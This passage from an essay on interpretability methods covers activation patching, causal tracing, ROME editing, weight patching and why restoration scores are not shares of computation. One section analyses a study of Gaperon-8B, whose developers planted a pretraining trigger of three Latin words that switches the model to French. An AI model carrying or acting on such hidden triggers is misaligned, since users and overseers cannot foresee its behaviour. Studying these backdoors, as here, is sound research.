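The neuron's high score doesn't mean that it produces the answer alone. Its saved value comes from the clean run, where the head had already delivered "Nobel" and "Peace" was in place, so the patch inserts a value that depends on those earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda give the general rule that the value patched into a component in layer *N* was computed from clean versions of everything in layers 0 to *N* − 1.

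A residual stream state inherits information from earlier layers because it is a running sum that includes their outputs. A single patch after layer 15 replaces the embedding, 15 attention outputs and 15 MLP outputs, and the attention outputs depend on clean states at earlier positions. The score measures the effect of replacing the whole sum.

If the scores in a column rise from layer 5 to layer 15, the state at that token has become more useful for producing the answer. When the subject spans several tokens, this may only mean that attention has copied information from "Space" to "Needle", so that the state at "Needle" now identifies the building. The scores fall again once the needed information has been copied to the last token. A peak can therefore appear at a layer whose weights do not contain the fact.

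In the Nobel circuit, the neuron that denoising identifies does store the phrase, because its weights link "Nobel Peace" to "Prize". But suppose layer 2 had another neuron that raised the logit of "Prize" whenever that word's logit was already high in the stream. Denoising this neuron might also restore the answer, even though its weights encode nothing about "Nobel". The scores would not show which neuron stores the phrase. Noising would not show this either, since it also picks out the head in layer 0, which would copy any word.

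To find how the components of such a circuit are connected, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest either randomizing only one of the two words at a time, to see which component depends on which word, or using path patching. With path patching, restoring two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to bring back "Prize". In a noising experiment, the researcher also has to leave a third path clean, from the head to the neuron. These methods show how the components depend on each other, but they do not test where the model stores the phrase.

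### The evidence for facts in the middle MLPs

The best-known storage claim in this literature is that GPT-2 XL stores facts in the MLPs of its middle layers. Meng and colleagues based this claim on three kinds of experiment, each supporting a different part of it, but people tend to remember it as the result of a heatmap.

The heatmap came from causal tracing on 1,000 statements that the model completes correctly. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and Meng and colleagues drew it ten times per statement. It reduced the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points by their count. They then measured how far different clean states raised the probability again:

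| Restored from the clean run | Position | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten layers around layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers, at their best | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 |
| Residual stream after the last layer | Last token of the prompt | 18.6 |

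(The paper's appendix puts the layer-15 peak at a probability of 15.0%, which would be a rise of only 6.5 points. The appendix gives the same 15.0% for the MLP outputs, so this may be a slip.)

The experiment's construction guarantees the value in the last row, and Meng and colleagues call the late site unsurprising. Their discovery was the early site, at the last subject token. They restored ten MLP or attention layers at once because restoring a single one had almost no effect, which is a reason not to read the MLP plot as pointing to one layer's weights.

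These results show that the state at the last subject token carries much of the necessary information, and that the middle MLPs' outputs supply a good part of it. To test whether the MLPs are necessary, Meng and colleagues repeated the residual-stream patches while "severing" the MLPs at the patched position. They fixed each MLP's output at its value from the corrupted run, so the clean state could not change it.

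With the MLPs severed, patches in the lowest layers lost their effect, while patches in higher layers lost little. Severing the attention layers produced no such pattern. An early state probably identifies the subject but has little effect until the middle MLPs process it, whereas a later state already contains the result. This is evidence of computation, which the plain heatmap does not provide. The same test would distinguish a toy model that looks up the city at the landmark from one that looks it up at the last token, even though their residual grids are identical.

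The severing test has limits. A patch after the last layer has no later MLPs to sever, so the severed and unsevered results must agree there in any model. Only the depth at which they converge is informative. The severed MLPs also still add the outputs they computed from the noised subject, and this interference, rather than a missing lookup, may cause some of the loss in the early layers. The result for attention makes it less likely that interference explains all of the loss.

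In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Severing the MLPs made a large difference that shrank after layer 8. This time they treated layers 3 to 8 as a group in which each MLP contributes part of the information, instead of picking out a single layer. Their editing method, MEMIT, spreads a new fact across all six layers.

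The storage claim is about weights, so Meng and colleagues also edited weights in GPT-2 XL. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix *W* of an MLP as a lookup table that maps a key vector representing the subject to a value vector representing information about that subject.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the method first records the key *k*\* at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

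$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Here *C* summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps preserve the values of other subjects. Λ is a vector proportional to the error *v*\* − *Wk*\*.

Meng and colleagues tested the method at layer 18 on 7,500 false facts. The new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they paraphrased the prompt. They also checked similar subjects for which the old answer was correct, and it was more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edits.

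Meng and colleagues then tried edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best at layer 18, close to the peaks from causal tracing. They took this to confirm that the MLPs there store the facts.

The agreement between the edits and the heatmap is weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than it seems. The search for *v*\* runs with the rest of the model in place, so *v*\* has to outweigh whatever the other layers add, including "Seattle" if it comes from one of them. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the original fact. Edits should also generalize best where the stream already identifies the subject's full name but that information has not yet reached the last token. The same conditions produce a peak in the heatmap.

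Meng and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning of a single MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning worked best at layer 1, or at layer 0 if they limited the size of the change. In GPT-J, the best layers were 21 and 0, respectively. If the best layer to edit were simply the layer that stores the fact, it should not depend so much on the editing method.

### Editing away from the peak

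Meng and colleagues compared an average heatmap with the average success of edits. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the two agree for individual facts. They used 652 facts from the same dataset, CounterFact, that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and recorded each layer's largest effect across tokens. This tracing effect is a restoration score that uses the probability of the true answer instead of the logit difference.

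They then used ROME to insert a false answer, in separate trials at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

Hase and colleagues found that edits to a fact in GPT-J generally don't work better in layers where the fact has a large tracing effect, although we would expect them to if the effect showed where the model stores the fact. At layer 6, the default edit layer for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on facts with a strong effect there. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. In regressions predicting edit success, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

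Those two percentages are less damning than they seem. The average edit score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the 94.7% must reflect the poorer results at that layer, and scores at the other layers vary too little for the tracing effect to explain much. The scores on paraphrased prompts are a better test because the layer explains only 27.9% of their variance. Adding the tracing effect explains only another 2.4 percentage points, so the connection is weak even where edit scores have room to vary.

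Inserting a false answer might also be the wrong task, since it doesn't require removing the true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks and three more editing methods. One method fine-tuned five adjacent layers, the same number that their tracing restored. It gave these results:

| Editing task | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
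| Insert a false answer | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Insert the answer the model gives for the noised subject | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Erase the true answer | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Strengthen the true answer | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Produce the true answer despite a noised subject | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The last task, fact forcing, is the most similar to causal tracing, since it uses the same noised input and has the same goal. The tracing effect added 3.2 points on this task, the largest gain for any combination of task and method on this measure. It added only 0.2 points on erasure, which seems the most relevant task for a claim about storage.

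The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for another dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, which should be the most favorable cases for a claim about location. For ROME on those facts, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

### What failed edits can and cannot refute

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where the model carries factual information as it processes a prompt, not where a change to its weights would work best. They do not conclude that the method is useless, and they credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The paper's introduction describes tracing peaks as places where facts are stored, but the word "carried" in its discussion describes the experiment more accurately.

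Hase and colleagues suggest that edits work away from the peak because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit to one layer could then override information that had built up over five or ten others. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

Both papers cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Zhao and colleagues, but they interpret it in opposite ways. Meng and colleagues take it to show that exchanging layers changes the model's behaviour very little, which supports their conjecture. Hase and colleagues take it to show that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, so they would be surprised if their own conjecture, which they leave untested, were true.

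Even if a peak fails to predict where edits will work, the fact could still be stored there. Suppose that only the weights of layer 15 contained the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. An edit at layer 6 could still succeed by adding enough of "Paris" to outweigh the "Rome" from layer 15. Edits would then work at both layers, so we couldn't tell from their success where the fact had been stored. We couldn't tell from erasing the fact either, because layer 6 could be trained to add something that suppresses "Rome". Results like these would also be consistent with a fact spread over twenty layers.

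The tracing effect measures what information states carry, so its failure to predict edits is weak evidence against a storage claim that rests on other evidence. Hase and colleagues did, however, refute the assumption that a tracing peak shows which layer to edit.

Editing work still commonly starts by locating a fact. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of interpretability methods, says the usual way to update a model's knowledge is to find the components that carry an association and then change their weights or activations. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), says that localization can find where knowledge is "most decodable or most causally influential", but its discussion of editing says that localization often means searching for the MLP blocks that store the knowledge.

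### Patching weights instead of activations

A more direct test is to change the weights of one component and leave everything before it alone. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) points out that activation patching changes the information flowing through a model, whereas finding the component responsible requires keeping the residual stream the same and changing the computation. Its method uses versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning on new facts. The researcher replaces the earlier model's weights with the fine-tuned ones for chosen components at chosen positions, such as the MLPs at the tokens of the first entity in a prompt.

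*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares weight patches with activation patches. It studies instruction following, not factual recall, mainly in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Its six tasks include writing in capital letters and avoiding commas.

For each task, they found a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with the instruction from the same prompts without it. They then gave the base model the tuned weights of a single head or neuron and measured how far the base model's internal state moved along this direction, on a scale where 0 is the base model and 1 is the tuned model. For comparison, they copied the same component's activation from the tuned model into the base model, using the same prompt and scale.

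An activation from the tuned model includes the effects of every tuned layer before it. Placing tuned weights in the base model avoids this inheritance problem in the Nobel circuit, because the weights receive input only from the base model's earlier layers, so any change must come from those weights.

For the task of writing in capitals, activation patching gave its highest scores to heads and nearby neurons in the middle layers, while weight patching gave its highest scores to neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads found by activation patching severely reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone brought back little of it. The early neurons had strong effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce the signal for following an instruction, and that the heads in the middle layers gather it and pass it on.

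To check whether the early neurons supply the middle heads, they traced the 20 top-ranked heads back to the neurons that feed them. For the capitals task, weight patching had also identified about half of these neurons on average. Across all six tasks, the overlap was about 35%.

This agreement is not fully independent evidence, because both the tracing and the shortcut that Sun and colleagues use to screen neurons for weight patching multiply weight changes by gradients. The shortcut is hard to avoid, since testing every neuron exactly takes about 25 hours on the smallest of their three main models and about 20 days on the largest. On the largest model, the shortcut and the exact test agreed on only about half of the top 1,000 neurons.

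Weight patching can also miss components that work only in combination. If tuning changed a head in layer 0 and a neuron in layer 1 so that each works only with the other, patching the weights of either one alone into the base model would have no effect. The risk is greater for later components, because the inputs they receive from the base model can differ more from those they were tuned with. This may partly explain why the method tends to pick out early neurons. The method may also underrate attention heads, since Sun and colleagues replace only a head's query and output weights, not its key and value weights.

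Weight patching gives "stored" a definite meaning by testing which weight changes between two versions of a model are enough to produce a behaviour. A suitable pair of versions would be hard to find for a fact learned in pretraining, such as the location of the Colosseum, because the model learns many other things over the same period. For a fact taught by fine-tuning, one could swap the weights of the layer at the peak between the original and tuned models. If the original model then gave the new answer and the tuned model no longer did, that would be good evidence that the layer's weights store the fact.

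## Why restoration scores are not shares of the computation

People usually look at a heatmap of heads or MLP layers to see how much each component contributes to the answer. It is easy to misread a score of 0.4 as 40% of the computation, and some papers encourage this by printing the scores as percentages.

A restoration score is the effect of one patch divided by the gap between two runs, and the components don't each account for a separate part of that gap. For the landmark prompts, with logit differences of +4 and −4, a score of 0.4 means that one patch moved the logit difference by 3.2, from −4 to −0.8, which leaves "Paris" about twice as likely as "Rome". The patch in the next cell may produce some of the same change, and nothing in the procedure makes the scores add up to 1.

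### Two heads in two circuits

Suppose that two heads in the same layer, A and B, carry everything that distinguishes the prompts, so that restoring both scores 1. The table puts example numbers on the two versions of the earlier toy circuit, one in which the answer needs both heads and one in which either head is nearly enough:

| Clean heads | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
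| A only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Denoising starts in the top row and restores one head, which gives each head a score of 0.1 in the first circuit and 0.9 in the second. Noising starts in the bottom row and corrupts one head, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.1 in the first circuit, a loss of 0.9, and from 1 to 0.9 in the second, a loss of 0.1. If these numbers were shares, each head would account for 10% of its circuit's computation by one method and 90% by the other, and the two heads together would account for 20% or 180%.

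Writing *r* for the restoration score of whatever is patched, the joint effect is the two single effects plus an interaction term *I*:

$$r(A,B) = r(A) + r(B) + I$$

The interaction is +0.8 when the answer needs both heads and −0.8 when either suffices. It also links the two methods. Corrupting A in the clean run leaves only B clean, so the loss is

$$r(A,B) - r(B) = r(A) + I$$

A head's noising loss therefore differs from its denoising score by exactly the interaction. The interaction is zero when restoring A changes the logit difference by the same amount whether B is clean or corrupted, as it does if the logit difference is the sum of one part that depends only on A and another that depends only on B.

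With more than two heads, there is an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on, and these terms can cancel. For example, with four heads, half of the gap might depend on having both A and B, and the other half on having either C or D. Using the same numbers as before, denoising gives scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45 for A, B, C and D, and noising gives losses of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. Both lists add up to 1, but they rank the heads in opposite orders. A total close to 1 is therefore no evidence that the effects are additive. Comparing each head's denoising score with its noising loss is a better check.

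The Shapley value, from game theory, gives scores that do add up. It averages a component's effect over every possible order of restoring the components. Here A and B each get (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5 in both circuits, so the scores don't show whether the answer needs both heads or only one.

Scores can also add up to more than 1 when components act in series. If a head in layer 3 sends all the relevant information to a head in layer 10, restoring either head gives a score of 1, and corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. The formula for the noising loss doesn't apply here, because corrupting the first head also changes what the second receives. The column of 1s in the toy lookup model comes from a longer chain of the same kind.

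Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, measured such a chain in a transformer with 8 layers and 25.7 million parameters. Xun trained it to predict the effect of an intervention in synthetic causal systems from a few records. When those records include plain observations with a misleading correlation, the model often gets the direction of the effect wrong. Xun then ran the model with zeros in place of the observations, copied the states at the observation records' positions into the original run, and scored how far the predicted slope recovered. Patching one layer at a time scored between 1.01 and 1.04 for each of the first four layers, and between 0.81 and 0.92 for each of the next three. The seven scores add up to more than 6.

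### Backup heads and opposing heads

Some heads in GPT-2 small behave somewhat like the circuit where either head suffices. When Wang and colleagues disabled a name mover head in the IOI task, backup name mover heads took over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend thinking of such heads as OR gates. This kind of compensation is known as the Hydra effect, and they cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues which found that later components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

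Suppose a name mover head adds 2 logits to a gap of 8. Without compensation, corrupting it would lower the score by 2/8 = 0.25. If backup heads supply 1.4 of those 2 logits, the measured loss is only 0.6/8 = 0.075. Corrupting the backup heads alone has almost no effect, because they are inactive while the name mover is intact. Corrupting them together with the name mover lowers the score by the full 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the original head usually remains visible, since 0.3 of a large effect is still fairly large. But its rank can change, because corrupting a head that adds 1 logit and has no backup would lower the score by 0.125, making that head look more important.

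Opposing heads cause a different problem, even when there are no interactions. Wang and colleagues also found heads in the IOI circuit that lower the logit of the correct name. Suppose two heads each raise the logit difference by 6, a third lowers it by 4, and the effects simply add, for a gap of 8. The scores are 0.75, 0.75 and −0.5. They sum to 1, and noising gives the same numbers, but two heads can't each perform three quarters of the computation. The scores are fractions of the gap, which is smaller than the combined size of the heads' effects because the third head cancels part of the first two.

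A negative score does not always come from an opposing component. The character-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* interprets every negative score as suppression of the correct answer, and a score of 0 as a sign that the component doesn't contribute. But in the circuit that needs both heads, a single head could easily score 0 and still be necessary.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a trigger during pretraining. The trigger is three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French. The clean prompt contains the trigger, the corrupted prompt has noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, and the score measures how far a patch restores the preference for French words. Patching any single MLP in layers 5 to 30 gave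 a score between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these negative scores to a mismatch between the one clean MLP output and the corrupted states around it, and do not think that the MLPs suppress French.

Noising the same component would help separate the two explanations. If the MLP really works against the answer, corrupting its output in the clean run should improve that run and give a score above 1. If the negative score came from a mismatch, the same corruption should have no effect or make the run worse. In the formula, *r*(A) is negative in both cases, but only the mismatch has a positive interaction large enough to cancel it.

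### A head that needs its surroundings

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found an example of the circuit that needs both parts while studying how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. In one pair of prompts, the clean prompt asks for the maximum of 70 and 55, and the corrupted one for the maximum of 33 and 55. The model appears to find the position of the larger number and then read the number there. A successful patch therefore makes it answer 33, the number in the first position of the corrupted prompt.

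Head 14 of layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second. To find heads like this, Hindupur and colleagues patched the heads of layer 14 one at a time, but patching a single head into a corrupted residual stream had almost no effect. So they restored each head together with the layer 13 residual stream at the same position, using either the full stream or one direction of it. As a baseline, they also measured the effect of restoring the stream alone. The amount by which the combined effect exceeds this baseline is *r*(A) + *I*, the head's effect when its surroundings are already clean. This value is much better than *r*(A) for finding the head, but it isn't the head's share of the computation either.

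They then patched single directions in the model's states and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. On 400 examples where only the first number differed, patching the direction that carries the first number in the output of head 14 worked 46.0% of the time. They had trained this direction to change the answer, which may be why patching it alone worked so much better than patching whole heads alone. Patching the direction that carries the second number never worked alone, but patching both directions worked 67.5% of the time, so the second direction added 21.5 percentage points despite scoring 0 alone. Part of this interaction may come from the all-or-nothing measure. A patch that moves the logits most of the way without changing the answer scores 0, and adding a second patch with only a small effect can then raise the score to 1.

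The effects of the two directions on the answer need not add up, even though the directions themselves are added in the residual stream. Neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 use the sum to compute which number is larger, and how much one number affects the result depends on the other.

In the same experiments, restoring part of a state had a larger effect than restoring all of it, which could not happen if the scores were shares of the computation. At the last token of the first number, restoring the full layer-13 state produced the right first digit in 7.2% of cases, while restoring a single direction of that state did so in 94.0%. Other parts of the full state evidently interfere with the change of answer.

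Hindupur and colleagues' version of the restoration score can also exceed 1 even when nothing has gone wrong. It uses the logit of 33 minus the logit of 55 in all three runs, but 33 doesn't appear in the clean prompt. If this difference is −1 in the clean run, −12 in the corrupted run and +8 after a successful patch (invented numbers), the score is 20/11, or about 1.8. They state that the denominator, which averages 10 to 13 logits, only provides a scale. Some of their plots clip the colours at 1 or 2, so readers need the numbers printed in the cells to tell higher values apart.

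### Dividing by a small gap

Restoration scores become unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, because the score divides the patch's effect by the gap between the two runs' logit differences. A patch that raises the logit difference by 0.4 scores 0.05 if the gap is 8, 0.8 if it is 0.5, and 8 if it is 0.05. If the model favours the correct answer more in the corrupted run than in the clean one, the gap is negative, so a patch that raises the logit difference gets a negative score.

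Some papers exclude pairs with a small gap between the clean and corrupted values. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* keeps a pair of prompts only if the model prefers the correct count in the clean run and the gap exceeds 0.5 logits. This removes the worst cases, but the cut-off is low. A pair with a clean value of 0.3 and a corrupted value of −0.21 passes, and any patch that raises the value by half a logit, for any reason, scores about 1. The models in that study were close to guessing on the full task, so small gaps may well be common. The paper also weights each score by its own size when averaging, which gives inflated scores the most influence.

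Xun excludes cases in which the two predicted slopes differ by 0.05 or less. In the control cases where the model already had a system's direction right, the patches should have changed little, but the slope still moved by 0.15 on average. Divided by a gap just above the cut-off, an incidental change of that size would give a score of almost 3. Xun also patched three random heads in one layer and got scores of around 0.4 in absolute value, which is a much better baseline than zero for judging whether a score is large.

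A cut-off is easier to defend when it comes from a control, such as measuring how far irrelevant patches move the output. If they typically move it by 0.15, the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs should be several times that size before anyone interprets a score of 0.3. Reporting the raw shift next to the score would let readers check this.

### A tally of percentages

Kulumba and colleagues write that the last MLP, in layer 31, accounts for about 63% of the total causal effect of the Latin trigger, though its measured score was 62%. They add 22% for the attention part of layer 17 to get 84%, and attribute the remaining 16% to distributed contributions and nonlinear interactions.

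The remainder is this small only because the sum leaves out most of the network. The 26 MLPs in layers 5 to 30 scored at least −5% each, so including them subtracts 130 percentage points or more. That takes the total from 84% to −46% or lower and the remainder to at least 146%. Kulumba and colleagues discount the negative scores because the patched outputs are mismatched with the surrounding corrupted states. But the patches at layers 17 and 31 also put one clean output among corrupted states, so the same caution applies to the positive scores. The layer 17 score is also doubtful because it varied widely between prompts, and zeroing out that layer's attention did not reduce the trigger's effect enough to confirm its role.

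The 62% is the easiest of these numbers to defend as a share because so little comes after the last MLP. The final residual stream is the stream entering that MLP plus the MLP's output, and the logit difference depends linearly on this sum, apart from a final normalization that rescales the whole stream. In principle, the effect can therefore be split into one share for each part. The complementary patch would test this split by restoring the stream entering the MLP while holding the MLP's output at its corrupted value. If that patch scored about 38%, the two shares would add up to 100%.

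Even then, 62% would be the MLP's share of the final addition to the logits, not of the work of recognizing the trigger. The last MLP's clean output depends on the heads in layers 3 to 7, which gather the trigger's tokens at the last position, so patching that output also restores what those heads contributed. The last MLP could not produce French without their signal, yet the ten strongest of them recovered only about 20 to 25% between them, and none recovered much more than 3%.

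The percentages also depend on the state of everything the patch leaves corrupted. Restoring the residual stream at the last position after layer 3 recovered 1% when the corrupted run had noisy embeddings, and 47% when it had common English words in place of the trigger. The denominator, which is the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, can't explain this difference. It was smaller with noise, about 6.4 logits against 7.9 going by the medians, and a smaller denominator makes the scores larger. Kulumba and colleagues had suspected beforehand that noise would widen the gap and that this would inflate the scores. Their other explanation is more plausible. The heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read the trigger's positions after the patch, and noise leaves them with nothing usable there.

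### Subtracting one effect from another

If effects were shares, one could subtract the effect of a part from the effect of the whole to get the effect of the rest. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, do this for Mamba-2.8b, a larger relative of the attention-free model that Jiang used. Each of its blocks computes two vectors at a token: a state *s*, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a gate *g*, which depends only on the current one. The block multiplies them entry by entry and passes the result through a weight matrix to get its output:

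$$o = W_o\,(s \otimes g)$$

Sen Sharma and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and the same phrase with Pelé. They scored restoration using the probability of the correct answer. To isolate the contribution of *W*<sub>o</sub>, they subtracted the gate's score from the score of the block's output. They took the result as evidence that *W*<sub>o</sub> plays a critical role at the last subject token in early and middle layers.

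The subtraction doesn't isolate *W*<sub>o</sub>. With a tilde for corrupted values and Δ for the difference between clean and corrupted ones, the change that a patch of the whole output transfers comes from

$$s \otimes g - \tilde s \otimes \tilde g = \tilde s \otimes \Delta g + \Delta s \otimes \tilde g + \Delta s \otimes \Delta g$$

The first term on the right is the effect of restoring the gate alone, the second is the effect of restoring the state alone, and the third is their interaction. In a one-dimensional example, suppose that from the corrupted run to the clean run, *s* goes from 1 to 3 and *g* goes from 1 to 2. Their product rises from 1 to 6, a change of 5. Restoring only the gate changes the product by 1, and restoring only the state changes it by 2. Subtracting the gate's effect from the total leaves 4, which is the state's effect of 2 plus an interaction of 2.

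None of that 4 can be attributed to *W*<sub>o</sub>, because the matrix is the same in both runs. Restoring *s* and *g* together reproduces the clean output exactly, leaving no effect to attribute to the matrix. The subtraction would be meaningful only if the interaction were zero, and it would then give the effect of *s*, which one can measure directly by patching *s*.

The other measurements in the paper fit an interaction well. At the last subject token, restoring the blocks' outputs had a strong effect, while restoring only the states or only the gates had a weak one. Sen Sharma and colleagues also ran a severing test like the one by Meng and colleagues. They restored the residual stream at the last subject token and held the gates there at their corrupted values. In roughly the first 27 of the model's 64 layers, this removed much of the effect of the restored stream. A gate that achieves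 little alone but does much damage when it is missing is what one would expect if the answer needs both factors. (The comparison is loose, since the first experiment restored windows of ten layers and the severing test covered all of them.)

Severing the blocks' outputs did more damage than severing either factor, but as Sen Sharma and colleagues note, it also severs both factors, so it isn't separate evidence for *W*<sub>o</sub>. Learning about that matrix itself requires changing weights. The group's ROME edits worked best on *W*<sub>o</sub>, but this is as weak a sign of storage as it was for GPT-2 XL.

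### When effects nearly add up

Treating scores as additive is reasonable when two components do not feed into each other, one's effect on later layers does not depend on the other, and the patches leave the final normalization roughly unchanged. Heads in the last few layers that write directly to the output come closest to meeting these conditions, although even they can interact, as backup heads do.

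Small changes also help. If patching A changes its output by Δ*a* and patching B changes its output by Δ*b*, the interaction is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{\Delta a^{T} H\, \Delta b}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where *H* contains the mixed second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the two outputs. Halving both changes halves each single effect on the logits but quarters the interaction, so interactions matter less for prompts that differ only slightly. Unfortunately, such prompts also tend to have a small gap, which makes the scores noisier.

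The gradient approximation that Nanda calls attribution patching is linear, so its estimate for two patches together is always the sum of its estimates for each. Where these estimates match the effects of real patches, both singly and jointly, those effects must be nearly additive. Nanda tested only individual patches, so joint patches need a separate check.

That check takes little compute for a short list of components. For each pair of prompts, testing ten heads in one layer takes ten denoising runs, ten noising runs and one joint patch. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 joint patches, and larger combinations quickly become impossible to test exhaustively.

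A different quantity, the single score a reward model gives a response, can be divided exactly into shares. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studies reward models whose last step is linear, so the score is the sum of what the embedding and every attention and MLP layer wrote to the final residual stream, each projected onto one direction, plus a constant. But a component's contribution to this sum is a poor predictor of its patching effect. Across about 695 pairs of responses per model, the mean rank correlation between the two was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other.

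Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways compensate for patched components. The two methods may also disagree because they cover different tokens. The contributions count only what a component writes at the last token, while the patches replace its output at every token, including earlier ones that attention reads. Either way, a component may be replaceable even if it writes a large amount to the output, or essential even if it writes nothing there directly.

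### Patching a whole set of components

Patching a set of components together avoids adding up single effects. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which patches components one at a time to find candidates, from confirmatory patching, which tests a proposed circuit as a whole. For confirmatory patching, they recommend corrupting everything outside the circuit and checking that the model still shows the behaviour. The corrupted prompts should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, which for IOI means changing all the names.

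If the behaviour survives, the components in the set and their interactions are together sufficient for it. The result doesn't show how much each component contributes or whether all of them are needed. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest such set. A large enough set will always succeed, because leaving every component clean gives the clean run. A random set of the same size is therefore a useful comparison.

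A low joint score does not rule out a small circuit. Xun selected eight heads and MLPs on one group of cases and patched them together on another, where they restored only 0.20 (confidence interval −0.43 to 0.67), not reliably better than random components. Xun concludes that the search found no small circuit and that the effect is distributed over the positions of the observation records. But the search began by choosing components individually, and components that work only in combination score close to 0 in such a search. It could therefore have missed a group of heads like A and B in the first circuit.

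## How the output measure and the layer window shape a peak

A single bright band in the middle layers of a heatmap can come from the researcher's choice of output measure and layer window, so it doesn't by itself show that the model does something important there and little elsewhere. The measure, which turns the model's output into a number, can make a gradual effect look sudden or hide it altogether. Restoring several adjacent layers in each patch can make a weak peak look strong.

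### Equal steps that look like a jump

Suppose a model considers only two answers, "Rome" and "Paris". The probability of "Rome" then depends only on the logit difference:

$$P(\text{Rome}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-LD}}$$

Suppose also that information about the landmark reaches the last token gradually. In that token's column of the residual-stream grid, the patched logit difference rises by exactly 1 per layer, from −4 to +4:

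| Layer | Logit difference | Restoration score | Probability of "Rome" | Log-probability | "Rome" ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | 0 | 0.02 | −4.02 | no |
| 11 | −3 | 0.13 | 0.05 | −3.05 | no |
| 12 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | −2.13 | no |
| 13 | −1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | −1.31 | no |
| 14 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | tie |
| 15 | +1 | 0.63 | 0.73 | −0.31 | yes |
| 16 | +2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | −0.13 | yes |
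| 17 | +3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.05 | yes |
| 18 | +4 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.02 | yes |

Every layer adds the same amount to the logit difference, but in probability the two middle steps add 23 percentage points each, while the first and last add only 3. A heatmap of probabilities would therefore make layers 13 to 15 look like the place where the model computes the answer. Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted probabilities stretches the curve to run from 0 to 1 but leaves its shape unchanged, so the middle layers would still stand out.

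Plots of single components have the same problem. Suppose five adjacent MLPs, each patched alone into the corrupted run, raise the logit difference by 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1. In probability, the same patches add 3, 10, 48, 10 and 3 percentage points, so a broad hump in logit difference becomes a spike in probability.

The effect of a patch on probability also depends on the starting logit difference. Adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability by 10 percentage points if the difference starts at −4, by 46 points if it starts at −1, and by less than 2 points if it starts at +4. Heimersheim and Nanda consider logits the more natural unit because components add their outputs to the residual stream. A component can easily add 1 to the logit difference regardless of the other components' outputs, but it can't easily add 20 percentage points of probability in every case. They allow for exceptions,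 such as a component whose output depends on the current logit difference.

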